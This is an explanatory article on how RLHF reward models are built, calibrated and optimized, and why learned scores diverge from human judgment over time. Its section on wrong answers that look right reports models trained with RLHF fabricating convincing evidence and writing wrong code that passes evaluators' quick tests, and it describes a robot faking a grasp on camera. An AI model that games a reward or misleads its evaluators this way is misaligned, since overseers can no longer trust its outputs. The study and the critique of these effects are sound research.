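# Why a reward model trained on past human labels is not human judgment, and how optimization exploits its errors

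## How human comparisons become a score that trains a model

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on labels, which are records of people's choices between outputs, so that it gives the higher score to the output people would prefer. They then train another model, the policy, to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

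The score is a substitute for a person's considered judgment, which is harder to obtain. Considered judgment means what the person would conclude about an output given enough time, the relevant facts and the chance to revise. The score can be wrong, and training that raises it also rewards outputs that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward function to their choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learning program did. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to language models. For summarization, they used 60,000 human comparisons but trained the policy on 2 million sampled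 outputs, many more than their labelers could have read. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used the method to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow a broad range of written instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the recipe for the resulting model, InstructGPT, as standard.

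In 2026, learned reward models are used mainly for open-ended requests. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes learned models that output a single number as still the standard source of reward in RLHF. Rules and automatic checkers now dominate for mathematics and logic, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer option for open-ended work, in which an AI judge grades each output against a written rubric.

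### One prompt, two answers, one label

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one example post, a nervous twenty-year-old man wants tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He will cycle to the beach with a woman he met at a festival.

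A policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, so sampling from it repeatedly gives different summaries. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. Summary B mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do. A labeler reads the post and both summaries, follows written instructions about what makes a summary good, and picks one. Suppose this labeler picks A, though another might well have picked B. The training data includes the prompt, the chosen summary and the rejected summary, but not the labeler's reasons.

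Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having labelers rank four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Both teams collected comparisons rather than marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

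### From many picks to a score

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, the network represents the prompt and output together as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. Before training, that sum means nothing. Training gives it a meaning by way of a formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, published in 1952:

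P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs for the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.00 and summary B a score of 1.15. The gap is 0.85, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)) is about 0.70, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 70% of the time. It would predict 50% with no gap and 88% with a gap of 2.

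Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

averaged over all labelled pairs. At a gap of 0.85 in favour of A, a label for A costs 0.36 and a label for B costs 1.21, so a confident prediction that turns out wrong costs more than a hesitant one. If 70 out of 100 people pick A, the gap with the lowest average loss is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 again. In other words the loss pulls the gap towards the log odds of the human choice. In practice few pairs get anything like 100 labels. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several labelers, and the reward model has to work out the odds by generalizing from similar pairs.

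Only the difference r_A − r_B appears in the formula and in the loss. Adding 100 to every score would give the two summaries 102.00 and 101.15 but leave the 70% prediction and the loss unchanged. A score of 2.00 therefore does not mean "good", and developers can choose where to put zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the fit either. This means a summary that scores 3 for one post is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 for another. The size of the gap does affect the prediction, since doubling every score would widen the gap to 1.70 and raise the prediction to 85%.

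### Calibration

Because score gaps translate into percentages, researchers can check them against what people choose. A reward model is calibrated if, at every percentage it predicts, people pick the favoured output about that often. For example, they pick it in about 70% of the pairs to which the model gives 70%. To test this, researchers take labelled pairs kept out of training, sort them into bins by predicted probability, and compare the prediction in each bin with the share of pairs in which people picked the favoured output. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common summary figure, the expected calibration error, which averages these differences over the bins and gives bins with more pairs more weight.

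A reward model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If the two outputs in each pair are in random order, a model that always gives the first a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on a standard benchmark and found that calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy.

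"All the pairs" in the definition has to refer to some particular set of pairs. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) makes this explicit. Its reward models were very well calibrated when trained and tested on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly underconfident on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The paper therefore concludes that the scores can be trusted to encode human choice probabilities "at least on-distribution with the training set", meaning on data of the same kind. Similarly, *WildReward* (2026) reports an average error below 3% on one part of the RM-Bench benchmark, after using half of the data to fit the two constants that convert score gaps into probabilities. That low error is not guaranteed for other prompts, other labelers or the outputs of a later model.

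Even within one data set, a reward model can be calibrated on average but wrong about particular subjects. For example, people might pick the favoured answer 60% of the time on cooking questions and 80% of the time on legal questions. If the data set has equal numbers of each, a reward model that gives the favoured answer a 70% chance in every pair is calibrated overall, but it is too confident about cooking and not confident enough about law.

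### Two ways to raise the score

The simpler method is best-of-n. The policy generates n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. No parameters change. For the Reddit post, best-of-16 would mean sampling sixteen summaries and discarding fifteen. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the reward model scores the kept output higher than a fresh single sample at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

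Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Over many thousands of rounds, the policy learns to produce high-scoring outputs directly, without generating several candidates and discarding the low-scoring ones.

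To compare the two methods one needs a measure of how far the result has moved from the reference policy, which is the policy before optimization. Researchers use the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

KL = average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), over outputs y from the optimized policy

where π(y) is the probability of an output under the optimized policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy, both for the same prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the two policies are identical the KL divergence is 0. If every output of the optimized policy is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was before, it is 1 nat.

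For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a version of this derivation. For a given prompt, each output has a position u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an output at position u by that factor. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over these highest-scoring draws is log n plus (n − 1) times their average log u. That average is −1/n, so the total is log n − (n − 1)/n.

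For n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Distance grows with the logarithm of n, so going further takes a much larger n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to n = 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and reached only about 10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, at most, best-of-n always returns the better output, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws rarely contain the same one twice. That is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph of text, but less so for a one-word answer.

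In reinforcement learning nothing limits the distance automatically, so developers commonly subtract a penalty. Instead of the bare score r(y), the policy trains on

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence, so β sets the size of the penalty for each nat of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common implementations give the score once, at the end of the output, but apply the penalty at each token.

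The best possible policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The gap of 0.85 between the two summaries therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.3 when β = 1, and by about 4,900 when β = 0.1. So a modest predicted preference of 70 to 30 can become a near certainty in what the policy writes if β is small and training runs long enough.

The coefficient on the KL penalty varies a lot in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1, and the researchers suspected it was unnecessary. Gao and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in most of their experiments.

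### When each step happens

In the robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people kept comparing clips of the program's current behaviour while it trained, and the reward function kept changing in response. Ziegler and colleagues tried both this arrangement, called online data collection, and an offline one in which people labelled only outputs of the original language model. Stiennon and colleagues then switched to large batches, alternating between a round of labelling and a round of training.

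To build InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained a policy to imitate demonstrations written by labelers. Labelers then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons from the newest policy, but most of their comparisons came from the earlier policies trained on demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the policy kept producing new outputs while the human choices behind its reward stayed fixed.

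Labels also reflect the world at the time they were collected. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the user prefers this answer. The loss function receives the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but no date, so training on this pair will still raise the score of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the other after South Africa has a new president.

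## What a human judgment contains that a learned score does not

Labels can go out of date, but a score can be wrong even when the labels are new. The labels may not match the rater's considered judgment, or the reward model may not match the labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind can reduce the second error but not the first.

### From considered judgment to label

Sometimes raters cannot see enough to judge correctly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing research by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its hand in front of them, which looked like a successful grasp on camera. Watching the clip for longer would hardly have helped the raters, because the flat image gave too little information about depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which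 made depth easier to estimate.

People who rate text lack evidence too. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues note that a labeler who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the customer wanted. Labels also depend on the instructions. The team prioritized helpfulness for the training labels, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Where these aims conflicted, the training labels therefore favored helpfulness over the qualities the researchers cared about most.

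Raters also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% that random choices between two outputs would give. Some teams therefore have several people label each pair. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts labeled each pair, and the majority decided. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question. Agreement varies with the difficulty of the comparison, the proficiency of the labelers and the quality being judged. Stiennon and colleagues found rates from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient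 on the easiest. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed 70% of the time about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness.

Some of this disagreement is about whether there is a difference at all. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) let six raters call a tie. The researchers left out one rater, who agreed less with the others. The remaining five agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of the conflicting verdicts, one rater called a tie and another picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. A form without a tie option would record many of those ties as preferences.

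People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, so nobody had to guess what someone else wanted. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some mismatches may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

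Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference at all. In the PRISM data, one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it can seem balanced or evasive. The researchers examined 44 such repeats and attributed 57% to raters having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. They picked these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages don't measure how common inconsistency is.

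A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better sense of how common this is. People rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and a few of the prompts made nearly the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of two such prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

Averaging over enough raters would remove these slips if they were random, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters may also be answering different questions. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another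 may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and asking each of them twice would not reveal the difference.

### Wrong answers that look right

Raters usually work quickly, and a wrong answer can look right to someone who spends only a few minutes on it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They used two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

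The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. For reading, 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts. The reading task had two versions, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and one with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, the model earned reward for passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the quick checks people tend to write.

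| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

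Actual correctness barely rose. The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). After RLHF, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass all the tests the evaluators wrote.

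The training setup had serious problems, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The policy therefore usually had no way to work out the correct answer. The reward model's input did not include the passage at all, so the model could only reward arguments for sounding right.

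Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations. They also tried the newer language model with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

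This removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people to this extent. The human verdicts are still informative about labels. People who had the passage, three minutes and money at stake accepted about 70% of the wrong answers from one of these models. A reward model that predicted those verdicts perfectly would give high scores to many wrong answers.

### From labels to model

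Now suppose the labels were perfect. The reward model would still have to score outputs that nobody had labelled, and it does this using a limited set of features. In the simplified form that Liu and colleagues use, where the features stay fixed and training only sets their weights, the gap between two outputs is

r_A − r_B = w · (φ_A − φ_B)

where φ is the list of numbers by which the network represents a prompt and output, and w is the list of weights. If some feature has the same value for both outputs in every labelled pair, it cancels out of this difference, and the labels contain no information about its weight. For example, suppose one feature tracks whether the sources in an answer exist, and in every labelled pair both answers cite real sources. The labels then do not determine how much the score should drop for an invented source. Two reward models that match the labels equally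 well can therefore disagree about it.

In practice, training adjusts the features as well as the weights. This helps, but if the network still represents a sound argument and a subtly broken one with the same numbers, both get the same score whatever the weights are.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, offer some evidence that missing features matter. They trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then added four explicit signals: the response's length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity and its similarity to the prompt. Every model improved, and the best reached 0.84. All four signals describe text the models already had as input, so part of the original shortfall came from how the models represented that text rather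 than from noise in the labels. However, the scores measure only how well the models match the labels, including any tendency of the raters to favour longer answers.

### One score for people who want different things

Pooling labels from different people causes a further problem that more data does not solve. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college could tell them about the Pell Grant, US financial aid for low-income students. Most of the students who give feedback have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

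Suppose 80 of 100 raters have high incomes and 20 have low incomes. One answer explains the grant, and another gives tips on application essays. The values below are invented.

| Answer | Value to each high-income rater | Value to each low-income rater | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the grant | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Gives essay tips | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The grant answer is worth five times as much on average. But if each rater picks the answer that is better for them, the essay tips win 80 of the 100 labels, and the reward model learns to score them higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and developers optimize it fully with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, it becomes about a million times as likely to give essay tips as the grant answer. In effect, every student gets essay tips, including those who needed the grant to afford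 college.

If the grant answer were worth 2,000 to each low-income rater instead of 20, the labels would be the same, and so would the score. The score would also be the same if all 100 raters were alike and mildly preferred essay tips, picking them 80% of the time. If the prompt mentioned the student's income, the reward model could learn to score the answers differently for low-income students and other students.

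Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives were in the comparison. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Pooling is much safer when the hidden context is just random error that adds the same kind of noise to every output, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value, under mild conditions. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

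The instructions that raters follow can be hidden context too. In Anthropic's data, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets of labels did so for 25.1%.

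The researchers also trained a model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, to reflect the disagreement in the labels. Ranking responses by a very low point in that range instead of its average cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

An older approach to disagreement among raters, which *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes, assumes that one label is right and estimates how reliable each rater is. It can produce good labels from non-experts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that disagreement can also come from ambiguity or differences in values, in which case pooling the labels determines whose reading the reward model learns. Each view is true of some data, but a dataset with only one label per pair does not show which applies to a given pair.

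A reward model can misjudge what a user prefers even when it has information about that user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave existing reward models notes about each user's life and preferences, along with the question and the answers. The models correctly predicted which answer the user preferred only 58.8% of the time, and they picked the personalized answer much more often than the users did. A model trained on other participants' choices about answers that used notes about those participants reached 72.8%. These figures cover only the clearest preferences.

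### An output that no rater has seen

Suppose a policy summarizes the earlier Reddit post about the first date and ends with "Heavy rain is forecast at the beach tomorrow." Suppose also that no labelled summary ever contained outside information and that the instructions to raters do not mention it.

A person comparing this summary with an ordinary one would probably notice something odd. The post does not say which beach it is, so they might wonder where the forecast came from. They could look up the weather, or ask the researchers whether a summary may add facts not in the post. They might decide that it may not, because a reader would think the young man wrote the forecast. Or they might decide that the instructions need changing, because a warning about rain would be useful to him. Either way, they could give their reasons, and other raters could apply those reasons to the next case.

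The reward model might give the same summary a score of 2.4. That score may be sensible, but you can't tell from it whether the forecast was invented or whether the summary is unlike anything in the training data. If the ordinary summary also scores 2.4, the model predicts that people would split 50–50 between the two, just as it would for two familiar summaries on which people really are divided.

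InstructGPT's labelers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues asked them to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. The reward model is trained on the resulting rankings, but it can't ask questions or skip inputs. During reinforcement learning it has to score every output the policy produces. A rater with three minutes may not ask anything either, and AI judges that write out their reasoning can do part of what a human rater does.

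Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters with judges in court, who also must apply general principles to cases that nobody foresaw. In their example, a user is tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer lists possible causes, including a brain tumor, a second tells the user to see a doctor, and a third says that all is well. A rater's choice depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and avoiding anxiety. The label records the winning answer but not this ranking, so it is little help in judging a new answer that both reassures the user and suggests a doctor. Courts build up precedents gradually, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas an AI system can repeat the same choice in millions of conversations as soon as it is deployed.

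### Where a reward model beats a single rater

For familiar outputs, there is a good argument that a reward model is a better judge than a person, because people are inconsistent. The model gives the same text the same score every time, and because it is trained on labels from many people, their individual mistakes partly cancel out. If 70 out of 100 people would pick summary A, a single rater goes against the majority 30% of the time, while a reward model that scores A higher never does.

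Ouyang and colleagues divided the InstructGPT labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of the choices made by labelers in the remaining group. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did.

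Much better accuracy may not have been possible. If the majority on every pair has the same size, p, two random labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 72.6% when p is about 84%. A perfect predictor of the majority would then match a single label 84% of the time. But if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect predictor would match only 72.6% of single labels. The real limit is between these two figures.

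In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, one rater's choice matched those of the others only 67.0% of the time on average. Pooling brings labels closer to expert opinion. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences can prioritize conflicting principles in nearly the same way people do.

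So for outputs like the labelled ones, a good reward model can predict what most raters would choose better than any one rater can. But the majority can be wrong. If every rater watches the same misleading video of a robot hand, a perfect predictor of the majority will give the fake grasp a high score. Ziegler and colleagues made this point about their own evaluation: using the same labelers to train and test a model shows that it fits their judgments, but "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about". The accuracy figures also come from held-out labels on the same kinds of output, so they are little evidence of how well the model would score the summary with the weather forecast. The model's consistency doesn't help there, because a rater who is fooled by that summary once may catch it the next time, but a fixed reward model will give it the same score every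 time the policy produces it.

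## How a reward model goes out of date

Once developers stop training a reward model, its scores stay fixed while the prompts, the outputs and the people around it keep changing. To see which of these changes matter, it helps to write the probability of any particular record in the labelled data as a product:

p(prompt) · p(outputs | prompt) · p(label | prompt, outputs)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each of these three factors can change after training.

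p(prompt) changes when people put the system to new uses. A company that built a summarizer for Reddit posts might start selling it to hospitals, whose letters look nothing like a post about a first date.

p(outputs | prompt) changes when a different policy answers the same prompts. This happens when developers switch to a newer language model. It also happens during RLHF itself, since the purpose of the training is to change what the policy writes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" for this case, the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the kind of outputs people compared and how well it does on the optimized policy's outputs. The gap can open when the policy finds styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the labelled data.

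p(label | prompt, outputs) changes when people would now label the same pair differently. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, name three causes: new information, a change in who is answering, and social or cultural trends. Developers can also cause it themselves by rewriting the instructions. The earlier question about the South African president is a case of new information: the right answer changes, but people's idea of a good answer does not.

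A reward model that correctly predicted people's choices for every possible prompt and pair of outputs would stay accurate when the prompts or outputs changed. Real reward models lose accuracy after such changes because their training labels cover only some prompts and outputs. If people's choices between the same outputs changed, even a perfect model would be wrong.

### Freezing the policy, then freezing the people

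Suppose the policy and the prompts never change, and the reward model is still comparing summaries A and B of the Reddit post about the first date. When the labels were collected, 70 out of 100 people picked A, so the reward model scores A 0.85 above B. Some years later, tastes have changed and only 40 out of 100 pick A. The gap should now be log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, but the reward model still gives 0.85. A check for unusual text would not detect the error, because no output is new. Adding fresh labels to the old ones would help only partly. With equal numbers of each, A wins 55% of the time and the gap is 0.20, which is wrong for both periods.

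Now suppose the labelers, their instructions and their opinions stay the same, but training moves the policy until most of its summaries end with a weather forecast. Every old label is still correct, and 70 out of 100 people would still pick A over B. But the policy now rarely writes anything like A or B, and the old labels contain no information about forecasts. In this case, developers can keep all the old labels and add new ones for the new summaries.

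Two tests can distinguish a change in people's standards from a change in the outputs they judge. The first is to ask people to label old pairs again, which would reveal a change in standards but not a change in outputs. The second is to train a reward model on the old and new labels together. If it does well on both sets, they probably do not conflict much.

A chatbot's prompt contains the conversation so far, including the policy's earlier replies. A new policy therefore changes the prompts as well as the outputs, which makes it hard to change one without the other.

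### Changing the prompts and the outputs separately

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed one factor at a time, though in a rather artificial way. They took an existing reward model and the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, keeping the labels the same.

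| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries did about three times as much damage as translating the posts. The translation itself may have caused some of that damage, since it can blur the difference between two summaries of the same post.

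In a second test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random. With slight damage, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With heavy damage, its confidence fell too, and it ended up better calibrated than on normal text. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real change in outputs. But if real outputs behave the same way, moderately unfamiliar ones are the most troublesome, because the reward model gets them wrong without its confidence dropping to match.

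A more realistic test uses answers from newer language models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges, which are language models trained to pick the better of two answers to a question. Developers also use judges as reward models. Each pair in the experiment contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. The labels came from an answer key, so changes in human standards could not affect them.

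The researchers sorted the models that wrote the responses into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%. On mathematics, every judge trained on the weaker group's responses did worse on the stronger group's. Strong models' mistakes might simply be harder to spot, so the researchers also trained judges on the stronger group's responses and compared both kinds of judge on the same test pairs. The judges trained on the stronger group's responses did better every time, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which the difficulty of the pairs can't explain. They also did about as well as the other judges on the weaker group's responses.

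Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions outside their training data than on new responses to questions they had been trained on, often by a large margin. Translated posts, by contrast, had only a small effect. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge can learn the solution to a mathematics problem during training and check new responses against it, whereas a Reddit post has no single correct summary to learn. Whether new prompts or new outputs do more harm probably depends on the task.

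### Meta's chat characters, September to December 2024

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of this kind from a Meta product with millions of users. It describes 15 successive versions of a language model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team gathered recent conversations, had annotators rank possible replies by how engaging they were, added these comparisons to the reward model's training data, and optimized the next version of the language model. In "static" chats, annotators read a finished conversation and judged the last reply. In "interactive" chats, they talked to the character themselves and judged its replies turn by turn.

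The team tested four reward models, each trained on all the comparisons up to a certain date, on four batches of comparisons. These are the accuracies on static chats:

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
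| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance on a batch dated less than a month later. Its accuracy on interactive chats started at 60.8% and then fell to 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on later batches, which is roughly chance. Retraining restored accuracy on each new batch to the old level or higher, with almost no loss on earlier batches.

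This is poor evidence that people's standards changed. If they had, some of the later labels should have contradicted the earlier ones, and a model trained on both should have been worse at predicting the earlier ones. Instead, the December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. Accuracy also fell at once and then stayed roughly level, which doesn't suggest a gradual change of taste. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant, which comes close to the thought experiment's condition that people don't change.

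A change in the annotators' standards could still have gone unnoticed, because a large reward model can fit contradictory labels if the old and new conversations look different enough to tell apart. Users' standards could also have changed without affecting these labels, which came from annotators following instructions rather than from users. For example, users could have grown tired of a certain kind of reply.

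New outputs from the policy are a better explanation than changing standards. Each round of labelling drew on recent conversations, and the policy changed between versions. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a setting where standards could not change. Another possibility is that the pairs became harder to judge, because as a policy improves, both of its replies to a prompt may be good.

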